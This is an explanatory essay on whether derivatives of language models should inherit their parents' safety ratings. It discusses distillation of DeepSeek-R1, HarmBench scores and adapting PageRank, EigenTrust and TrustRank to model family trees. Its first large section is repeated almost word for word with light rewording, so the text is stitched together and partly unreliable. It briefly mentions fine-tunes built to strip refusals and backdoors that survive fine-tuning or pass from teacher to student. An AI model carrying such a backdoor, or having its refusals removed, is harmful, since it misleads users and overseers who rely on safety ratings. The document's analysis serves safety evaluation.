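# Should Fine-Tuned and Distilled AI Models Inherit Their Ancestors' Safety Ratings? Reputation Scores on Model Family Trees

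## How models descend from other models, and what inheriting a rating would mean

Training a large language model from scratch takes enormous amounts of text and computing power, so most people who want their own model modify one that somebody else has published. The modified version is called a derivative, and other people can make further derivatives from it. Many of these models are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload or download a model. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the site as of June 2025 and found 1.82 million models, about 540,000 of which had pages naming a model they came from.

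Safety tests mostly cover the well-known models near the top of these chains, and the people who make derivatives seldom repeat the tests. Letting a tested model's rating pass to its descendants could fill the gap. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, passes importance along the links between web pages, and EigenTrust passes trust between the users of a file-sharing network. Whether safety ratings can be passed on similarly depends on what a derivative receives from its parent, which varies with the method used to make it.

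### Five ways to make one model from another

A model's behaviour comes from its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. In full fine-tuning, a developer continues to train an existing model on new data and lets every parameter change. If W stands for the parent's parameters, the child's parameters begin as W and end as W + ΔW, where ΔW is the change made by the new training. The term "fine-tuning" applies whether ΔW is tiny or large enough for the model to have learned a new language.

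Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) takes less computing power than full fine-tuning because the developer freezes W and trains only a small set of parameters, often an add-on called an adapter. In LoRA, a popular kind of PEFT, the adapter for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters might be two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is ΔW. That leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. *AdapterHub* (2020), an early library and website for sharing adapters, let people publish an adapter alone and add it to the frozen parent when they needed it. A developer can also add ΔW to W permanently, as *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) did between rounds of training. This produces a complete model with no separate adapter to inspect. Most generative models on Hugging Face now rely on adapters, according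 to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

Merging requires no further training. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of how ancestry predicts performance, describes merging as averaging the parameters of several parent models. For two parents, the simplest recipe is αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the parents' parameters and α is the first parent's share. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study that infers ancestry from parameters, built its test merges with shares of 50/50 and 25/75. It used two refinements of plain averaging, called TIES and SLERP. TIES discards small parameter changes and resolves sign conflicts before combining the rest, while SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of parameters instead of a straight line. With any of these methods, the merged model has not been trained to behave well as a whole.

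Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each parameter less precisely, for example in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. The developer adds no new data and intends no new behaviour, so ΔW is only rounding error. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning*, each cycle of unpacking a 4-bit model, merging in an adapter and rounding again introduced a relative error of about 0.1 to 0.3%. But a small numerical error doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises people who upload quantised copies to document differences in performance.

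In distillation, the developer instead collects the teacher's outputs and trains the student to imitate them. The student doesn't need any of the teacher's parameters, so the two models can differ in size and design. But the student has to start from some set of parameters, and developers usually take those from an existing model as well.

### The two parents of a distilled student

A distilled student thus usually has two parents. The weight parent supplies its starting parameters, and the teacher supplies the answers it learns to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made one such student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The weight parent was Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned the Llama model for two to three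 passes over about 800,000 examples and applied no reinforcement learning (training by reward) afterwards.

The teacher's contribution can be large. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examined a sibling of this model that DeepSeek made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the same examples. It measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The student's share stayed clearly above its weight parent's as k grew, which suggests that the student had gained ways of reasoning from R1 that its weight parent lacked. A record that listed only the weight parent would omit the source of much of the student's ability.

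A safety score for the finished R1 describes a somewhat different model from the one that taught the students. About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were reasoning problems, and DeepSeek generated those answers with an intermediate version of R1, saved after its first stage of reinforcement learning. The other 200,000 or so drew on the training pipeline of an older model, DeepSeek-V3. R1 itself later went through a second stage of reinforcement learning, with a safety reward model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The students learned from data that came before this stage. Some caution may have reached them through the DeepSeek-V3 examples, but Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that no safety-specific training is documented for the students.

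The weight parent is uncertain too, because published sources disagree. DeepSeek's own table lists Llama-3.1-8B, while NVIDIA, which also offers the student to developers, lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its page for the model. *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) explains that Meta put the Instruct version through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stages in which developers normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek made the student, so its account is the better evidence. Anyone who relied on NVIDIA's page would give the student a rating from a model that had received training its real parent never had.

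### Drawing the family as a graph

A lineage graph records these relationships. Its nodes are models, and its edges are arrows from a parent to a model made from it. Chen and colleagues write each edge as a triple of the base model, the derived model and the operation that links them. The graph has no loops, because a model has to exist before anyone can make another from it. It is only loosely a "family tree", since a merge or a student has more than one parent, and one merge in their data has 65.

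In a small example family, B is a base model. A company fine-tunes B into a chat assistant, F. A university trains a student, S, which starts from B's parameters and imitates an outside teacher, T. A hobbyist merges F and S in equal parts to get M, and someone else publishes Q, a 4-bit copy of F that runs on a laptop. In the family tree, an arrow runs from each parent to its child, and every arrow carries parameters except the one from T to S.

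Real records often lack that arrow. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the guide to the page that describes each model, lists four relations an uploader can declare between a model and one or more base models: adapter, merge, quantised and finetune. Distillation is not among them, so S would normally appear as an ordinary fine-tune of B.

What counts as descent is open to dispute. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report from the companies Cisco and VAIL, counts formal distillation but excludes training on another model's synthetic data when that is the only link. The R1 students are hard to classify under this rule because DeepSeek calls them distilled but made them by ordinary fine-tuning on text that R1 generated. In a system that passes ratings along the edges of a family tree, their classification determines whether R1's rating affects theirs at all.

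### What a safety rating measures

A safety rating summarises how a model did on stated tests, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. A related measure is the jailbreak success rate, the share of adversarial requests (ones worded to get around a model's safeguards) that obtain a harmful answer. Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek tested R1 on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and reported scores under four conditions, where higher means safer:

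| What the test covered | Without DeepSeek's filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning and answer | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| R1 with its reasoning hidden | 58.0 | 96.3 |

The parameters are the same in all four cells. The filter is a separate system that DeepSeek runs on its own service. It checks conversations for risky keywords and sends suspicious ones to another model for review. People who download R1 or make a derivative of it do not get the filter, so any score R1's descendants inherit has to come from the column without it.

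A single number also mixes different kinds of harm. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak HarmBench result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. On DeepSeek's in-house test of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, which covers discrimination, crime, other harmful behaviour and ethics, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the filter and 8.5% with it. The filter also raised the share of refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%, a drawback that a score for unsafe answers alone would not show. Some tests also leave out part of the output. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored refusals with a standard tool that receives only the prompt and the final answer, so harmful material in a model's written reasoning would not affect the result.

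A refusal score measures what a model tends to do, not what it can do. A model that can write malicious software but refuses to may score the same as one that can't write it at all, but the first is much more dangerous if later fine-tuning removes the refusals. Capability and tendency may also be passed on in different ways, so a student model could acquire its teacher's skills without the same tendency to refuse.

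Defects in a model's files are another category. Some models are saved in pickle, a Python file format that can run hidden code when a user opens the file. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied nearly 17,000 models that a security scanner had flagged, mostly for problems unrelated to what a model says to its users. One of them, a small sentiment classifier, had 24 fine-tuned children, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. Yet across all the flagged models, only 43 of 419 children were flagged themselves. That figure may be too low, since most of the classifier's children had never been scanned. The flagged models named 530 parents, of which at most 57 were flagged, so many of the defects probably first appeared in the descendants. A developer can remove this kind of defect by saving the same parameters in a safer format, which doesn't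 change the model's behaviour. A refusal score and a file warning should therefore not pass through the graph by the same rule.

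## How models descend from other models, and what inheriting a rating would mean

Training a large language model from scratch takes enormous amounts of text and computing power, so most people who want a model of their own modify one that somebody else has published. The modified version is a derivative, and other people can make further derivatives from it. Many of these models end up on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload or download a model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, found 1.82 million models on the site as of June 2025, about 540,000 of which had pages naming a model they came from.

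Safety tests mostly cover the well-known models near the top of these chains, and the people who make derivatives seldom repeat them. Letting descendants inherit a tested model's rating could fill the gap. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, passes importance along the links between web pages, and EigenTrust passes trust between the users of a file-sharing network. Whether safety ratings can pass between models in the same way depends on what a derivative receives from its parent, which varies with how it was made.

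### Five ways to make one model from another

A model's behaviour comes from its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. In full fine-tuning, a developer continues to train an existing model on new data and lets every parameter change. If W stands for the parent's parameters, the child begins as a copy of W and ends as W + ΔW, where ΔW is the change from the new training. The term "fine-tuning" applies whether ΔW is tiny or large enough for the model to learn a new language.

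Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) takes fewer computing resources because the developer freezes W and trains only a small set of parameters, often an add-on called an adapter. In LoRA, a popular kind of PEFT, the adapter for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters might consist of two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is ΔW. That leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. *AdapterHub* (2020), an early library and website, let people publish an adapter alone and add it to the frozen parent when they needed it. A developer can also add ΔW to W permanently, which produces a complete model with no separate adapter to inspect. Most generative models on Hugging Face rely on adapters, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

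Merging combines several parent models without further training, so nobody has trained the resulting model to behave well as a whole. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of how ancestry predicts performance, describes a merge as an average of the parents' parameters. For two parents, the simplest recipe is αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, where α is the first parent's share. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study that infers ancestry from the parameters themselves, built its test merges with shares of 50/50 and 25/75, using two refinements of plain averaging. TIES discards small changes and resolves sign conflicts before combining the rest, while SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of parameters instead of a straight line.

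Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each parameter less precisely, for example in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. The developer adds no new data and intends no new behaviour, so ΔW is only rounding error. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) put the relative error at about 0.1 to 0.3% for each cycle of unpacking a 4-bit model, adding an adapter and rounding again. *Witness Overlap* could still tell parent from child in all 37 pairs after rounding every model in three families to 8 bits. But a small numerical error doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises people who upload quantised copies to document differences in performance.

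In distillation, the developer collects a teacher model's outputs and trains a student model to imitate them. The student does not need any of the teacher's parameters, so the two models can differ in size and design. But the student has to start from some set of parameters, and developers usually take those from an existing model.

### The two parents of a distilled student

A distilled student thus usually has two parents, a weight parent that supplies its starting parameters and a teacher that supplies the answers it learns to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made one such student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its weight parent was Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Its teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned the Llama model for two to three passes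 over about 800,000 examples and applied no reinforcement learning (training by reward) afterwards.

The teacher's contribution can be large. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examined a sibling of this model, which DeepSeek had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the same examples. The paper measured the share of problems that each model solved at least once in k attempts. The student solved a clearly larger share than its weight parent however large k became, which suggests that it had gained ways of reasoning from R1 that its weight parent lacked. A record of the weight parent alone would omit the source of much of the student's ability.

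A safety score for the finished R1 describes a somewhat different model from the one that taught the students. About 600,000 of the 800,000 training examples were reasoning problems, which DeepSeek answered with an intermediate version of R1, saved after its first stage of reinforcement learning. The other 200,000 or so drew on the training pipeline of an older model, DeepSeek-V3. R1 went through a second stage of reinforcement learning only after this data was produced, using a safety reward model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Some caution may have reached the students through the DeepSeek-V3 examples, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found no documented safety training for the students themselves.

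The weight parent is uncertain too, because published sources disagree. DeepSeek's own table lists it as Llama-3.1-8B, but NVIDIA, which also offers the student to developers, lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its page for the model. *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) explains that Meta trained the Instruct version with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stages in which developers normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek's account is the better evidence because DeepSeek made the student. Anyone who relied on NVIDIA's page would give the student a rating from a model that had received training its real parent never had.

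### Drawing the family as a graph

A lineage graph records these relationships. Its nodes are models, and its edges are arrows from a parent to a model made from it. Chen and colleagues write each edge as a triple of the base model, the derived model and the operation that links them. The graph has no loops, because a model has to exist before anyone can make another from it. "Family tree" is a loose name for the graph, since a merge or a student has more than one parent, and one merge in Chen and colleagues' data has 65.

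Suppose a small family of models starts with a base model, B. A company fine-tunes B into a chat assistant, F. A university trains a student, S, which starts from B's parameters and learns to imitate an outside teacher, T. A hobbyist merges F and S in equal parts to get M, and someone else publishes Q, a 4-bit copy of F that runs on a laptop. In the family tree, arrows run from B to F and S, from T to S, from F to M and Q, and from S to M. Every arrow represents inherited parameters except the one from T to S, which represents only imitation.

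Real records often lack that arrow. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the guide to the page that describes each model, explains that uploaders can name one or more base models and lists four relations: adapter, merge, quantised and finetune. None of these covers distillation, so S would normally appear as an ordinary fine-tune of B.

What counts as descent is open to dispute. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report from the companies Cisco and VAIL, counts formal distillation as descent but excludes training on another model's synthetic data when that is the only link. The R1 students are hard to classify under this rule because DeepSeek calls them distilled but made them by ordinary fine-tuning on text that R1 generated. In a system that passes ratings along the edges of a family tree, this classification determines whether the teacher's rating affects the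 student's at all.

### What a safety rating measures

A safety rating summarises how a model did on stated tests, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. A related measure is the jailbreak success rate, the share of adversarial requests (ones worded to get around a model's safeguards) that obtain a harmful answer. Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives four different scores for R1 on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, where higher means safer:

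| What the test covered | Without DeepSeek's filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning and answer | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| R1 with its reasoning hidden | 58.0 | 96.3 |

The parameters are the same in all four cells. The filter is a separate system on DeepSeek's own service. It checks conversations for risky keywords and sends suspicious ones to another model for review. People who download R1 or make a derivative of it do not get the filter, so any score R1's descendants inherit has to come from the column without it.

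A single number also combines different kinds of harm. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak HarmBench result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. On the company's in-house test of 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, other harmful behaviour and ethics, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the filter and 8.5% with it. The filter also raised the share of refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%, which a score based only on unsafe answers would not show. Some tests also leave out part of the output. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored refusals with a standard tool that receives only the prompt and the final answer, so harmful material in a model's written reasoning would not affect the result.

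A refusal score measures what a model tends to do, not what it can do. A model that could write malicious software but refuses may score the same as one that lacks the skill, but the first is much more dangerous if later fine-tuning removes the refusals. Capability and tendency may also pass to descendants in different ways, so a student model could learn its teacher's skills without learning the same caution.

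Defects in a model's files need a different inheritance rule from refusal scores. Some models come in pickle, a Python file format that can run hidden code when a user opens the file. A developer can remove this defect by saving the same parameters in a safer format, which doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied nearly 17,000 models that a security scanner had flagged for this and other threats. One of them, a small sentiment classifier, had 24 fine-tuned children, only four of which had moved to a safer format. Yet across all the flagged models, only 43 of 419 children were flagged. That figure may be too low, since most of the classifier's children had never been scanned. The flagged models named 530 parents, of which at most 57 were flagged, so many of the defects were probably introduced in the descendants.

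### Three policies for an untested model

Under full inheritance, an untested derivative receives its parent's rating unchanged. Suppose F refuses 90% of harmful requests in a test and nobody has tested the rest of its family. Q then receives a rating of 90%. Half of M's parameters come from S, which has no rating, so the system needs a rule for combining a rated parent with an unrated one. B and S receive no rating, since ratings pass only from parent to child.

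A second policy discounts the rating by distance. One simple formula is βᵈr + (1 − βᵈ)r₀, where r is the tested ancestor's rating, d is the number of edges between the two models, β is a number between 0 and 1, and r₀ is a default for models with no tested ancestor. With β at 0.8 and a default of 50%, Q receives 82% and a fine-tune of Q about 76%. As the distance grows, the rating approaches 50%. Counting edges is crude because light rounding and long retraining each count as one step. A system could set a different β for each operation, but only if someone had measured how much each operation changes a model.

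The remaining policy allows no inheritance without a new test, so Q and M stay unrated until somebody tests them, however close they are to F. Testers could still use the lineage graph to decide where to look first.

One argument for inheriting ratings is the amount of work needed to test every model separately. Chen and colleagues count some 27,000 new models a week on Hugging Face, so DeepSeek's 1,120 questions alone would generate about 31 million answers to grade every week. Many of those models do not produce text, but even a tenth of that total would be a lot to grade for a single test. Developers often don't supply results either. In a sample of 378 popular text models, Chen and colleagues found that 83% came without any performance figures. For most derivatives, then, the practical alternative to an inherited rating is no rating. The parent's score is also evidence about its derivatives,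 because a fine-tune starts as an exact copy of its parent and a quantised model stays numerically close to it. Inheritance can also be used to pass on warnings. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, survived later fine-tuning, and others in which specially built backdoors passed from teacher to student. When testers find such a fault in a parent, it is reasonable to suspect all its descendants at once.

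The argument against inheritance is that people are using a different model from the one that was tested. The parent's test could not cover the weight change ΔW, which the derivative's maker chooses. Some makers choose it to remove refusals, and full inheritance would then give their model a high score for the property they removed. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that further fine-tuning could compromise the model's protections. Even if children closely resembled their parents on average, a person looking for a harmful model could seek out the exceptions. An inherited score may also do more harm than no score, because a careful user who finds no rating may test the model but may trust an inherited 90% without testing.

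Good and bad ratings need not follow the same inheritance policy. A clearance inherited in error can expose the public to an unsafe model, which is worse than making a developer run one unnecessary test, as a mistaken warning may do. A system could therefore pass warnings down and require a new test for every clearance, although this would penalise developers who had repaired a faulty model.

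## Theory: what PageRank and EigenTrust compute on a family tree of models

A rule for inheriting ratings has to work for a whole family at once, including merges with several parents and chains of many steps. PageRank, its relative TrustRank, and EigenTrust each use a whole network to compute a score for every node. But on a family tree of models, those scores have little to do with safety.

### Three algorithms that pass scores along links

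*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) introduced PageRank as a way to measure the interest and attention that people devote to web pages. A page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of a page p as

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on page q, and N is the total number of pages. Each page therefore splits its score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor α, usually 0.85, sets how much of a page's score comes from the pages that link to it. The rest is the same for every page. A computer starts with equal scores, applies the formula to every page and repeats until the scores settle. A page's final score is the share of time a person would spend on it if they clicked links at random but,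 15% of the time, jumped to a random page instead.

EigenTrust replaces links with experience. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks in which some users upload fake or infected files. Each user i first counts the satisfactory downloads from another user j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives sᵢⱼ. The algorithm then sets negative results to zero and divides by the total, so that each user's ratings of others add up to 1:

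cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0)

A user whose results for three others were 6, 2 and −3 would give them ratings of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This step stops malicious users from awarding one another unlimited trust. Finally, the algorithm combines everyone's ratings and gives more weight to the opinions of trusted users:

tⱼ = (1 − a) × Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + a × pⱼ

Here tⱼ is the overall trust in user j, and pⱼ is a starting value that is positive only for a few users the operators already trust, such as the network's designers. The constant a plays the same role as 1 − α in PageRank. Without the pre-trusted users, a group that praised only its own members could capture much of the trust in the network. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. Kamvar and colleagues report that the system greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of users colluded against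 it.

TrustRank is closest to what a safety rating system would need, because it starts from a small number of expensive inspections. It uses PageRank's formula but gives the fixed amount only to pages that a human expert has examined and approved, called seeds:

t(p) = α × Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) × d(p)

For an approved page, d(p) is 1 divided by the number of seeds, and for every other page it is zero. The algorithm chooses candidates for inspection by how many other pages a reader could reach from them. Gyöngyi and colleagues tried this on 31 million websites. One of them inspected 1,250 sites by hand and accepted 178 as seeds. The team then ranked all the sites by TrustRank, divided the ranking into 20 groups and checked a sample. The top five groups contained virtually no spam. Under PageRank, almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second group were spam.

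1,250 inspections improved the ranking of 31 million sites. The method relies on the observation that people who write good pages seldom link to bad ones.

### Scores that flow down and scores that flow up

PageRank's only input is the links, so anyone who applies it to models must first decide which way the links point. The small family from earlier illustrates both choices. F and S descend from B, S also learned from T, M merges F and S, and Q is a copy of F. The table gives each model's PageRank with α at 0.85, as a multiple of the fixed amount that every model receives.

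| Model | Score flows from parent to child | Score flows from child to parent |
|---|---|---|
| B, the base model | 1.00 | 3.54 |
| T, the teacher | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| F, the chat assistant | 1.43 | 2.28 |
| S, the student | 2.28 | 1.43 |
| M, the merge | 3.54 | 1.00 |
| Q, the 4-bit copy | 1.61 | 1.00 |

A hobbyist's untested merge ranks first when scores flow down, because it has the most ancestors, and the base model ranks first when they flow up, because it has the most descendants. F's refusal of 90% of harmful requests in a test doesn't affect either column.

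The score a model passes down to each derivative also shrinks as the number of derivatives grows. A base model with 32,497 derivatives would pass each of them 0.85/32,497 of its score, or about 0.0026%. A model with only one sibling would receive 42.5% of its parent's score. Gyöngyi and colleagues justify this division on the web by arguing that people take less care over each link when they put hundreds of them on a page. But the developer of an open model doesn't select its derivatives, so their number is no evidence about the quality of any of them.

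TrustRank uses the test result, but it divides scores in the same way. Suppose F passes its test and becomes the only seed. Q and M then each receive 42.5% of F's score, although Q is nearly identical to F and M takes half its parameters from an untested student. If ten more people uploaded copies of F, Q's share would fall to about 7% even though Q had not changed. B, S and T would score zero.

Upward scores avoid this dilution, but they measure popularity. People may build on a model because it is capable, has a generous licence or fits on their hardware, and none of these makes it safe. In EigenTrust and TrustRank, a node with no incoming links scores zero unless it is a seed. When links run from child to parent, every untested model without descendants therefore scores zero, and these are the models most in need of a rating. The web has a similar problem on a smaller scale. TrustRank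 could not distinguish between more than 13 million of the 31 million sites because they had no incoming links.

The scores also lack the concrete meaning of a refusal rate, whichever way they flow. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe a comparable ideal for web pages, in which 70 of every 100 pages with a trust score of 0.7 are good. They consider this very hard to achieve and aim instead to rank better pages above worse ones. In their worked example of seven pages, the two approved seeds score only 0.18 and 0.15. A bad page scores 0.13 because one of the seeds links to it, slightly more than a good page's 0.12.

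EigenTrust's scores are relative too. Kamvar and colleagues point out that when a user rates two others equally, both may be very reputable or both may be mediocre. Because the algorithm sets negative ratings to zero, it also treats a user with a bad record the same as a stranger. A safety system built this way could not pass on a warning that a parent model had failed a test.

### Averaging the parents' ratings

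A rating keeps its original scale if the system averages scores instead of dividing them. Each model's rating then equals the weighted mean of its parents' ratings:

s = Ws

In this equation, s is the list of all the ratings and W is a table with one row for each model. Each row contains the weights of that model's parents, which add up to 1. The row for an equal merge of two models has two entries of 0.5, while the row for a quantised copy has a single entry of 1. A base model has no parents, so its row contains only zeros.

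EigenTrust solves a similar equation, which has a useful solution on a file-sharing network because users rate one another in loops. Anna may rate Ben, who rates Carla, who rates Anna. A family tree has no loops, so the only solution is a rating of zero for every model. In the example, B and T have no parents, so the mean of their parents' ratings is an empty sum, which is zero. F takes its rating from B, and S takes the mean of B and T, so both get zero, and then so do M and Q.

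The same thing happens in any family tree. W contains the weights of parents, W² those of grandparents, and W³ those of great-grandparents. Every chain of ancestors ends somewhere, so some power of W is all zeros, which makes W nilpotent. In the example, the longest chain has two steps, so W³ is zero. If s = Ws, then s also equals W²s, W³s and so on, which means s must be zero too.

EigenTrust's pre-trusted users would prevent this by adding artificial links from every node back to the seeds, so the calculation would have a nonzero solution. But every loop in the network would pass through an artificial link, so the scores would still be relative and depend on the choice of seeds and the constant a.

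A simpler repair is to hold the ratings of tested base models fixed and average parents' ratings only for the models below them. Suppose that testers rate B at 90% and T at 50%, and that the system gives S's two parents equal weight. F and Q then receive 90%, S receives 70% and M receives 80%. Each descendant's rating is a weighted average of the base models' ratings, with M's being three quarters B and one quarter T. The equal weights for S are a guess, because the graph doesn't show the relative influence of a weight parent and a teacher.

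In a family with a single tested base, the repaired equation gives every descendant the base's rating, however it has been modified, which is the same as full inheritance. If the base is rated 90%, the equation only ever averages 90% with 90%. A fine-tune that removes all refusals gets 90%, and so does a merge of five such fine-tunes.

### Six harmless conversions against one harmful fine-tune

Damping offers a way out, because it lets ratings fade with distance. Balija, Singal and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Fabric*, propose a damped average for networks of AI agents that trust one another:

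s = αWs + (1 − α)e

The list e contains a starting value for each agent. If every agent has the same starting value, which the proposal allows, every agent also ends with that value, because the average of equal numbers is the same number. A family tree of models would avoid this only because the tested models have their own ratings.

Take a chain in which every model has one parent. The base has a tested rating of 0.90, the starting value for untested models is 0.50 and α is 0.85. Each derivative's rating is 0.85 times its parent's plus 0.15 × 0.50. After k steps, this comes to

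sₖ = 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.85ᵏ

| Steps from the tested base | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.789 |
| 3 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 0.709 |
| 5 | 0.677 |
| 6 | 0.651 |

Suppose the six steps are conversions between file formats, none of which changes how the model behaves. The final copy would still refuse 90% of harmful requests, but its rating would be 0.651. Suppose also that somebody fine-tunes the base on data chosen to remove its refusals. That model would be rated 0.840 because it is only one step from the base, so anyone choosing by rating would pick it over the safer copy.

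Bad ratings fade in the same way. If the base had scored 0.20, its first copy would get 0.245 and its sixth 0.387, so an unsafe model would seem to improve each time someone saved it in a new format.

A statistical argument supports a formula of this shape. Tall parents tend to have tall children, but on average the children are closer to the population's mean height. Similarly, if random influences make derivatives differ from their parents, the best guess for an untested derivative lies somewhere between its parent's rating and the average for all models. When ratings vary as much among children as among parents, the ideal damping factor is the correlation between parents' and children's ratings. Somebody would have to measure that correlation, because the usual value of 0.85 comes from web search, where it describes how often an imaginary reader follows a link. The argument also assumes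 that the influences are random, and a fine-tune designed to remove refusals is not, since its maker knows which way the rating will move.

The damped rating also combines test results and ancestry in one number. A score of 0.651 might mean that a model refused 65.1% of requests in a test, or that its distant ancestor did well and nobody has tested the model itself. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, separates evidence from the lack of it by splitting an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The expected value is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, set by what one would expect without any evidence.

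In the chain, the tested base starts with 0.90 belief, 0.10 disbelief and no uncertainty. Suppose each step turns 15% of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty. After six steps, belief is 0.34, disbelief is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.62. Counting half of the uncertainty as favourable gives 0.651 again. The three figures are more useful than the total because they show that most of the rating is guesswork. But they don't correct the rating of the model with its refusals removed. Its uncertainty is only 0.15 after one step, so the system would give it a badly wrong rating with fairly high confidence.

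### Why a derivation is not an endorsement

These failures all stem from what the links mean. EigenTrust and TrustRank both assume that trust is transitive: if Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Eric, Alice has reason to trust Eric. *Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) had already questioned this assumption in work on computer security. *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) noted that modelling trust as transitive is convenient because it makes trust easier to hand on. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) describes trust as transitive, with some loss at each step, but adds that it depends on context. For example, somebody may trust a contact for professional advice without trusting anyone on another platform for financial advice.

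In Jøsang's example, Bob is a babysitter Alice trusts, and Eric is the mechanic Bob relies on for car repairs. This doesn't mean Alice should trust Eric with her child, or even with her car. But if she knows Bob is a good judge of mechanics, his recommendation gives her a reason to use Eric. Trusting someone's recommendations (referral trust) is different from trusting them to do the job (functional trust). In a valid chain, every link except the last must be referral trust, the last must be functional trust, and the recommendations must cover the job in question.

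A safety test partly fits this pattern. If a user trusts a laboratory to test models properly, and the laboratory finds that F refuses harmful requests, the user has referral trust in the laboratory and functional trust in F. The chain ends there because F has not recommended Q. Even if it had, refusing to help with a crime would not show that F was good at judging other models. The laboratory could still vouch for Q if it had evidence that 4-bit rounding rarely affects refusals, but it would be relying on that evidence about rounding rather than on a recommendation from F.

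EigenTrust extends trust beyond the first functional link by assuming that users who provide good service also judge others well. Kamvar and colleagues reason that a user who shares genuine files will probably also rate other users truthfully. This is plausible for people, since dishonesty would affect both, but a parent model does not rate its derivatives.

The web and a family tree of models also differ in who creates the links. Whoever writes a good web page chooses its links, so good pages seldom point to bad ones. In a family tree, the maker of the derivative creates the link, and the parent's developer can't prevent it once the parameters are public. Gyöngyi and colleagues discuss a similar case on the web, where spammers post links on an unmoderated message board and a good site then points to spam. They treat such boards as exceptions, but every openly published model is in the same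 position. Somebody who wants a model without refusals has good reason to start from a capable, well-tested parent. Links from good to bad, which TrustRank needs to be rare, may therefore be common among models.

A developer's choice of parent model reveals little about the parent's safety, though one could argue that it makes the derivative endorse its parent rather than the reverse. Software packages, the reusable pieces of code that programs depend on, raise a similar question. Researchers often use PageRank to find the most important packages in a dependency network. But developers add a package for some function it provides, often without reading its code, and each package may bring in others they have never heard of. An abandoned package keeps a high score as long as other software still depends on it. The score does help show how much would break if the package disappeared. Similarly,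 an upward PageRank on models could show which base models have the widest influence and so deserve testing first.

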